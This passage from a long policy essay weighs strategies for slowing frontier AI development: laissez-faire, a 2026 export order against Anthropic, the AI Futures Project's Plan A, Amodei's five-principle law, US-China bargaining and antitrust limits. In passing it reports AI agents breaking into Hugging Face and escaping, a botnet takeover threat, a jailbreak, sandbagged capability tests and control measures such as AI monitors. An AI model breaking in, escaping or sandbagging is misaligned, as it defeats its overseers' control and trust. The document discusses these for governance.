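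Cox's position is consistent, because the China argument is about speed. It counts against rules that cause long delays, but hardly against making companies report accidents or guard their model weights from Chinese spies. It also counts against slowing down voluntarily. In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, Sacks says that if Americans "just pause all development", China will race ahead. Yet he had just told the two leading American companies to go ahead and slow down. A month's delay helps a Chinese competitor just as much if Anthropic chooses it as if Congress imposes it. Sacks could reply that a company can speed up again the next day, while an agency, once created, tends to stay. The China argument also assumes that China would keep going if the United States slowed down, which depends on what the two governments could agree to and verify.

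### Eighteen days in June

Laissez-faire also needs a government that keeps to it. The Trump administration seemed the most likely to do so. In May 2025 it announced that it would scrap the previous administration's limits on exporting AI, saying they burdened companies and stifled innovation. A year later it considered ordering a formal government review of new models before release. Alberto reports in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that Trump postponed the order and the White House made the review voluntary. The White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plan but apparently not their smaller competitors, so leading companies can get privileged access to officials even without a regulator.

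Anthropic released Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a government letter forbidding any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, to use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. It says it had about 90 minutes' warning. The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, essentially by asking it to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said other companies' models could do the same.

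The order probably rested on a 2018 export law, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Officials had mostly used this power to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and had never used it this broadly. They didn't publish the order or their reasons, or explain why it covered only Anthropic. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* points out that applying the same rule to every company would make frontier AI unprofitable and perhaps illegal to develop, because so many of the researchers are foreign. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that customers who had begun using the models to find flaws in their own software had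 to stop.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. The administration had opposed mandatory testing, but it obtained something close to it from one company, without a law or a public standard.

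The order meets all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an extraordinary intervention. It responded to harm that hadn't happened, fell on a company rather than on anyone who had misused the model, and bypassed normal lawmaking. Political motives may have played a part. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and in March a judge called a federal ban on its models "First Amendment retaliation", although an appeals court sided with the military in April. There was no federal AI department, but officials still exercised the arbitrary power that Sacks expects from one, and he defended the order the next day.

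Every developer now knows that it could receive such a letter. Laissez-faire arguably survived, since most companies never received one and the models came back after 18 days. Anthropic responded by asking for a law that lets the government block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. A company can plan around a rule like that and appeal decisions made under it. As models become more capable, officials will probably find more reasons to step in, and without settled rules they will have to improvise each time.

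### What laissez-faire has to assume

Laissez-faire has an advantage over a pause because it needs no agreement between rivals. How much developers lose by racing depends on the danger. In the low-danger game, two racing developers have an expected payoff of 35 each, compared with 40 if both held back. Many people would accept that small loss to avoid treaties and inspectors. In the high-danger game, racing developers expect −40 each instead of 40. The case for laissez-faire therefore depends on either the danger being low or customers and courts being able to make racing much less attractive.

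Courts would find that difficult, because they award damages for harm rather than for haste. In both games the only harm is the catastrophe, so liability would have to work through smaller, earlier accidents. These would have to happen early enough, become public, and resemble the disaster closely enough for a judge to see the connection. The company would also have to be able to pay. The Hugging Face break-in was about as useful a warning as anyone could hope for, but its victim publicly excused the company responsible.

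The assumptions about people are just as demanding. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," Sacks told CBS. He is asking executives to decide for themselves to forgo potentially enormous profits while their competitors carry on. Liability, professional pride and fear for their own lives give them some reason to do so, and Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that such reasons have some influence. But a developer that found a serious alignment problem might need to wait years. Officials also have to leave the companies alone even when a new model frightens them. The Trump administration had made a policy of doing so, but it intervened three days after Anthropic released Fable 5.

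## Plans that slow development without stopping it

Many people who fear an intelligence explosion still reject all three strategies. They doubt that governments could maintain a pause for decades, and they don't want patients to wait that long for better medicine. They expect open weights to give everyone access to the most dangerous models. Under laissez-faire, they think customers and courts would react only after an accident, which might be too late. They would rather let companies keep building more capable AI, but only as fast as safety research can keep up.

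In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he thinks holding back technology has usually been a terrible bet, but he expects an uncontrolled intelligence explosion to end in oligarchy or extinction. Amodei made a similar argument in September 2026, writing that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Alexander supports Plan A, which needs a deal with China, while Amodei would start with the AI companies themselves and American law.

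### How Plan A unfolds

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040; without a deal, it would arrive in 2030. After several alarming models appear in the late 2020s, Washington concludes that it is losing control of AI. Washington fears that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down alone, so the president proposes a joint system of rules. China, which is behind and would gain from rules that keep the two countries level, accepts.

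The two governments first tell the few companies that design advanced AI chips (such as Nvidia and Huawei) and the few that make them (such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC) to supply only licensed customers. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other's chips are doing. Some of the monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to get ready.

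From the early 2030s, the companies that build AI today train new models in these data centres under a ceiling on capability. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and the same rate, so neither gets ahead. Customers everywhere can use the resulting models. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but they have little say in the rules.

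Most of the progress under the ceiling comes from adding chips, because the plan holds back new methods. Inspectors can count chips and keep them in a guarded building, whereas a new method would also make a cheating government's hidden chips more powerful. But any surprise discovery could then run on an enormous stock of chips. If the deal collapsed, the same stock could produce a very fast race, which is why the AI Futures Project also wants each country to be able to destroy the other's AI data centres. A commenter on the project's announcement prefers the opposite mix, in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let methods improve. Methods would improve slowly because researchers would have less compute for experiments. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years.

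Around 2035 the two governments stop raising the ceiling, leaving it at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. These systems may be similar enough to today's that current alignment methods, which partly work, will still partly work on them. If the methods fail, the data centres' operators rely on control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor every action and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers deliberately build some misaligned models, under strict containment, to find out what they would try. None of these measures would contain a superintelligence, so the halt has to come before one is built.

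During the halt, billions of copies of these expert-level systems work on alignment while others work on medicine, energy and most other problems. Growth is still enormous in the scenario, with an annual payment to each citizen rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Around 2040, once researchers are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers, while elected and party leaders continue to make ordinary policy. The AI systems start an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. Alexander says this last step comes so quickly only for the sake of the story. If the systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure of superintelligence, he would give them that time.

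### Why its supporters would not go slower

Alexander worries mainly that the deal would collapse during a longer slowdown. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A government might also have hidden the 1.5% of chips that, by the project's estimate, inspectors would miss. The project calculates that a covert program of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

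Alexander also expects dangerous systems to eventually run on hardware too ordinary to inspect. Finally, AI might help prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and each year of delay leaves people exposed to those dangers. On this point, he thinks decades of delay are acceptable but centuries are not.

These are good reasons to use the time quickly, but they don't show that researchers can solve alignment before the time runs out. Alexander speaks of about ten years of work with expert-level AI, while the scenario's dates allow about five. If ten years were too few, governments would have to choose between trusting their weapons to systems they weren't sure of and holding a weakening agreement together. Some supporters of Plan S would plan for more than 25 years from the start. They accept a greater risk that the agreement will break in exchange for a better chance of solving alignment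 if it holds.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei became convinced that the industry had to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

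He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little by studying them. Today's models do both, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. His September plan had three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, then coordinate within democratic countries on standards and limits. Finally, governments would seek an understanding with China while keeping controls on chip exports.

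In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out one by one:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use |
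| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access much like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build the next ones, except for safety work |
| Pacing | A qualified agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without matching improvements in safety |

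The rules would cover only frontier companies, and states could pass stricter ones. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm. The first principle would have applied to the OpenAI prototype behind the July escape. The fifth most resembles Plan A's ceiling, but Amodei gives no values for the thresholds. On the same day, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed successive limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before each one.

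Amodei opposes a general pause because he worries about authoritarian states and because of AI's great benefits. A pause that included China would remove the first concern, so in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support one, and suspects that he would not. If he would not, his case depends mainly on the belief that careful work can make the risks very small. thezvi points out that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this.

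### What a 90-day wait would do

The fourth principle is the most specific, and its effect depends on how quickly a developer produces new models. Suppose a company normally finishes a much better model every 60, 120 or 360 days, and it must wait 90 days before using each one for research. In the strictest case, the company makes no progress towards the next model until the wait ends. In the mildest, it uses earlier models for research and keeps to its old schedule.

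| Normal interval | Interval if research stops during the wait | Best model available if research continues |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 150 days (2.5 times as long) | One generation behind half the time, two generations behind the other half |
| 120 days | 210 days (1.75 times as long) | One generation behind three quarters of the time |
| 360 days | 450 days (1.25 times as long) | One generation behind a quarter of the time |

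The wait slows a fast developer much more than a slow one. If automated research cut the interval to ten days, the strict version would make it ten times longer. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming should expect the rule to slow development only a little.

Research would continue during the wait, so the true delay lies between the two cases. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of progress toward superintelligence. A simulated 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because researchers could keep using AI models only slightly worse than the newest. That is far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, although the agency could lengthen the wait.

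Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Gould and Bostock calculate that it delays superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström gets a higher figure by assuming that nothing happens during the wait. He supposes that six more generations separate today's models from a point of no return, so 14-day waits would gain 84 days. On the same assumptions, 90-day waits would gain 540 days, which is within Amodei's range. The rule's success therefore depends heavily on how useful the older models are for research.

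A company could also try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. To prevent this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements would add up until they triggered a new one. Under this proposal, companies could continue training during the wait. Stopping training too would gain more time, but better methods would accumulate in the meantime, and companies would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

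### Too weak or too convenient

Rep. Greg Casar, who wants a ban on superintelligence, replied to Amodei that blog posts are nice but laws are better. Amodei is also asking for a law, so they disagree about what it should prohibit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to approving models one at a time because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, and they fear that companies would continue to act dangerously with official approval.

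Their colleague Eli Lifland thinks Amodei badly underestimates how much time is needed to make the risk very small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that it would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably needs an international deal. Lifland would halt American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal was serious, and then negotiate.

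Other critics think the proposal serves Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the November essay appeared eleven days after the company's shares began trading. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says the rules would let established companies keep out new ones and that Amodei has no plan for restraining the regulator. The rules wouldn't apply to most startups, but delaying every frontier company equally would benefit Anthropic by roughly preserving its position near the top.

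Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks Anthropic's lobbying contradicts it. The essay calls for stronger federal powers and for letting states go further. Bullock says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, an industry draft from October, would override some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. He suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. This would be a fair test because the company's response would be public and it couldn't pass by supporting a weaker bill.

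### Stronger rules for one country

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes stricter measures that the United States could adopt without waiting for China. As a stopgap, it suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would amount to a temporary pause. After that, they might have to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

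Safety research is hard to separate from other AI research, so the project would require companies to publish it. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors got free. The project acknowledges that fixed shares gain most of their time while AI systems are still relatively weak, even though extra time is more valuable later, when the systems are more dangerous and can help more with alignment.

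Another option, similar to Amodei's wait but three times as long, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A developer that produced a new generation every 60 days would have to work with models four or five generations old. An untrustworthy new model would also get fewer chances to sabotage research or shape its successor.

In the long run the project would prefer a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would stop companies that exceeded the limit. In the project's illustrative figures, the risk is 75% at full speed and about 40% under this system if the United States still has to stay ahead of China. A total of 40% allows each of three companies a risk of roughly 1% a month for about 17 months. By comparison, American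 aviation rules allow one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A limit on risk would let a company move faster when it had good evidence of safety, but companies would pressure the assessors, and bias in an assessor's judgement would be hard to prove.

### Spending a lead, or extending it

The amount of safety work Plan C allows depends on the size of the lead. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a single company's lead is short. If a law slowed all of them together, what would matter is their lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates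 that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. MIRI estimates that China would catch up in only about six months.

Plan C could therefore work if about a year of extra effort is enough for alignment, and if American companies can keep their models from being stolen during that year. The leading company also has to start slowing down before it gets close to superintelligence, because the temptation to continue will be greatest at that point.

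Lifland would turn to Plan B, which includes sabotaging Chinese AI, only if negotiations had failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. The United States would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China. For this to work, the sabotage would have to delay China much more than Chinese retaliation delayed the United States, without starting a war. Sabotage would also give China little reason to believe a later American offer of a deal, so trying Plan B too early could rule out Plan A.

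### Assumptions carried over

Plan A depends on most of what a pause requires, including leaders in both countries who take the danger seriously, reliable inspections and an agreement that lasts for years. It gives governments and voters more reason than a pause does to keep the agreement, because they get better AI while it is in force. But a ceiling on capability, unlike MIRI's limits on compute, requires regulators to measure what a model can do, and a company might deliberately make its models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on the relevant tasks. Amodei's fifth principle also depends on measuring what models can do.

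Both plans, like the openness strategy, assume that people outside a company will notice its mistakes and that officials will act on what they find. Plan A would open all research to the public, while Amodei would rely on a few evaluators inside each company. thezvi welcomes the evaluators but reports that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts the value of written risk assessments, because a company could write them to satisfy the law without changing what it does.

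Amodei takes from the market the idea that competition can reward caution, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that cost little. But Amodei admits that a company influences its rivals more when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Plan A relies less on competition to make companies careful, but it leaves the same companies to build the expert-level systems that governments would later trust with nuclear weapons.

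## Would rivals agree?

A slowdown would need the consent of very few people, and six could settle most of it: the American and Chinese presidents, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. The four company leaders have all said that AI could be extremely dangerous. Optimists conclude that coordination is easier than people usually assume, since these six could negotiate a deal and pay experts to work out the inspections.

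One objection is that executives don't fully control their companies. Investors gave them money to build more capable AI and might replace anyone who stopped. An executive may also believe that a rival's superintelligence would be far more dangerous than their own, and so think it worse to lose the race than to keep racing. A deal that bound every company would ease the pressure from investors, who would have no faster company to move to. It would ease the fear of a rival only if the executive trusted that rival to keep to the deal.

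### What a deal is worth to each side

In Plan A's scenario, the United States has a significant lead in AI by 2029, and its advantage in compute makes the lead grow. China has a motive to accept rules that enforce a tie because it expects to lose the race.

The race game at the start gave both sides even odds. Suppose instead that the United States would win 80% of the races that don't end in catastrophe, with the other illustrative numbers unchanged. An agreement that both sides keep is worth 80 in total, 40 for each. What a country expects from racing is the least it should accept in a deal:

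| Chance of catastrophe if both race | United States, 80% likely to win | China, 20% likely to win | China, if it thinks the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 8 | 35 |
| 60% | −28 | −52 | −40 |

When the danger is high, almost any agreement is better than racing. When it is low, an equal split of the 80 available suits China but gives the United States 40, which is 22 less than it expects from racing. The two could still make a deal that gave the United States between 62 and 72, perhaps by letting it keep more of the world's AI chips. But if China thinks it has an even chance of winning the race, it will want at least 35 while the United States wants at least 62. Those demands add up to 97, so no split of the 80 would satisfy both.

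In a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, the blogger 1a3orn suspects that China is confident in its technological position. The United States leads in AI models, rockets and commercial jets, while China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial and humanoid robots, and a growing list of other technologies. China's leaders may not expect to fall behind in AI, or may doubt that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Either view would give them little reason to accept what 1a3orn calls one of the most invasive deals in world history.

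Kokotajlo accepted that this would significantly undermine the argument about China's motives. He added that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind generally does. This reasoning holds only if the two sides agree on which is falling behind. In the example, the deal fails because their estimates of their own chances add up to 130%. If they keep those estimates, a deal becomes possible once both put the chance of catastrophe above about 15%. So persuading Beijing that the race is dangerous may be more useful than persuading it that it is losing.

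Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, describes the same difficulty from the American side. Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, and these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. I think the example suggests that this obstacle is serious when both governments consider the danger low, and much smaller when they don't.

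### Deciding what to ban

Even a government that wants a deal will ask how the parties would settle disputes. Plan A describes in detail how the two countries would inspect each other's data centres, and how each could destroy the other's. Its only method for deciding which kinds of AI training to prohibit is bargaining between the leaders.

1a3orn thinks this gap would put governments off signing. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, exists largely to produce different results from a plain contest of strength. Plan A would also replace a vague danger with a definite one, since a rival could cripple a signatory's economy, possibly over a quarrel unrelated to AI. 1a3orn doubts that the gap is an oversight, because each of the two countries would probably reject a procedure that the other would accept, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

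Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and had chosen to let governments handle cases one by one. He has said he would welcome a better procedure, and the simplest is a default rule for when the governments disagree. MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China a veto each, which suits a pause because a deadlock leaves the ban in place. Plan A could similarly prohibit each new training method until both governments approved it. Either government could then block the other's most profitable ideas out of spite, but both would know before signing that a method stays banned if they disagree.

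### Letters and endorsements

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. By that evening 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter as companies. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

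The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signers and said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself. People in an assurance game would ask for this, but signing such a letter also takes little commitment.

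Early in September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on the companies to set up a framework for "Mutually Agreed Pacing" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). A few days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's answer on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report both remarks in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

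Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with him the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, dismissed the risks as overblown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the proposal in his response. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody buys a dangerous product. Meta's position matters because it would have its best chance to catch up if four of its rivals slowed down.

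President Trump rejected the idea within two days. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Altman had just said that the companies would need their government's help with international coordination.

Trump and Bessent gave different reasons. Bessent's first was that China wouldn't stop, an objection that a verified Chinese halt would answer. Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, which would be a reason to race even if China stopped. Bessent also said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, so he may hold both views.

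### What Beijing and Washington have said to each other

Bessent spoke as if China had already refused a slowdown, but nobody has reported an American offer of one. Beijing's first official response was to Amodei's essay. Asked about it, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

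Neither statement rejected slower development, but both objected to the rest of Amodei's proposal. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* explains that the proposal called for both verifiable agreements with China and tighter controls on chip exports, so that American companies could slow down and still stay ahead. Friedman expected Beijing to see a similar deal as containment.

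On 13 September Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. Fear of AI in an enemy's hands is as good a reason to race as to negotiate. Officials would have a much clearer reason to negotiate if they feared that AI would escape everyone's control, but Chen's warning, as reported, wasn't about that.

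The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. On 20 September Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a communication channel for concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed on an alert system for serious incidents at the White House later that month, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's word for AI in general. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

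An alert system could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack by the other. It wouldn't show either government how fast the other was developing AI, and a slowdown needs that assurance. As of mid-November, public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

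### The antitrust obstacle

Companies also face legal limits on what they may agree on with competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements between competitors to restrict output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could count as one, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

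The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no company can be sure the others will pause. A formal contract would provide that assurance but could be illegal. In a third version, each company signs a contract only with an independent auditor, who triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

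Felstead's most important point is that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Arguing that the agreement protects public safety might not help. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused. State attorneys general and private customers can sue even if the federal government does not.

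On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of making an illegal deal. The accusation is based mainly on what the companies' leaders had published six days earlier. The plaintiffs say that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their lead attorney says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A few public statements of agreement seem weak evidence of a conspiracy, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against anything more definite.

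Antitrust officials mostly think the companies are exaggerating the problem. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier company with a concern would get a meeting. Both remarks appear in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which also distinguishes sharing information about a flaw in a model from agreeing on how fast to develop models. The first is similar to sharing technical information about cyber threats, which the two agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally do. The second is much closer to restricting output.

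Independent lawyers disagree about how antitrust law would treat a slowdown. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, so an agreement to prevent one is lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have announced joint safety procedures and let slower releases follow.

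Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July. A House version has supporters from both parties. According to PolicyRisk (2026), the Senate bill would give companies a defence in antitrust suits if they could prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security. The bill is about sharing information on the risks of frontier models, so it probably wouldn't protect a promise to delay them, which is the harder problem. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026).

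Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that makes developers stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Amodei's proposed law would work roughly this way. So antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement among the companies, but not to regulation.

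### Would they sign if they could?

The 2026 statements fit two explanations. The people who made them may want to slow down but have no assurance that others would too. Or they may have noticed that they can safely call for a slowdown because the president has ruled one out.

Some of their actions did require sacrifices. OpenAI paused a form of training after the July break-in, and Altman said he would delay selling shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. These steps suggest that both companies take the danger seriously, but they don't show that either would accept a binding agreement, because a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

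The lobbying is more ambiguous. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points out that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. Under Anthropic's October draft bill, a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. That is far from a slowdown, though CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "more than other frontier labs have done".

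The race game suggests a better test, which is whether companies would open their own laboratories to inspectors if their rivals did the same. In the low-danger version, a developer races whatever its rival does, so it has no use for proof that the rival has stopped. In the high-danger version, that proof is valuable. A developer that gives its rival an even chance of holding back expects −5 if it holds back too. If it could see the rival's choice first, it would hold back only if the rival did, and would expect 0. Companies that lack only assurance should therefore be willing to make concessions to get it, including accepting inspections. Wanting to inspect a rival is little evidence of this, because any company would like to see a competitor's secrets.

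A company could take this test now by writing a contract that binds it to stop at a stated capability once its main rivals have signed. It could name the inspectors and the penalties, and take the draft to the meeting Woodward has offered. Signing first would put it at little disadvantage, because the contract would have no effect until the others joined. Altman has already said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin giving the public confidence in its safety work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). If the Justice Department approved such a contract and a company that had called for a slowdown still refused to sign, a lack of assurance would no longer explain its refusal.

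Governments could do the equivalent by paying for the verification tools the July letter asked for. The tools would cost little compared with a data centre, and building them wouldn't slow American AI at all. An administration whose only real reason for not pausing was that "the Chinese won't pause" would want them urgently. Beijing could show the same interest by offering to let inspectors count its AI chips in return for looser export controls. If it refused that trade even on generous terms, Bessent's guess about China would look much better supported than it does today.

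## Could cheating be detected?

A country that joined a pause or a slowdown could cheat by misusing chips in a data centre that inspectors know about, or by hiding chips and running a covert project elsewhere. Inspectors would have to catch any violation that could lead to superintelligence, and catch it early enough for other governments to respond. They wouldn't have to catch every smaller violation.

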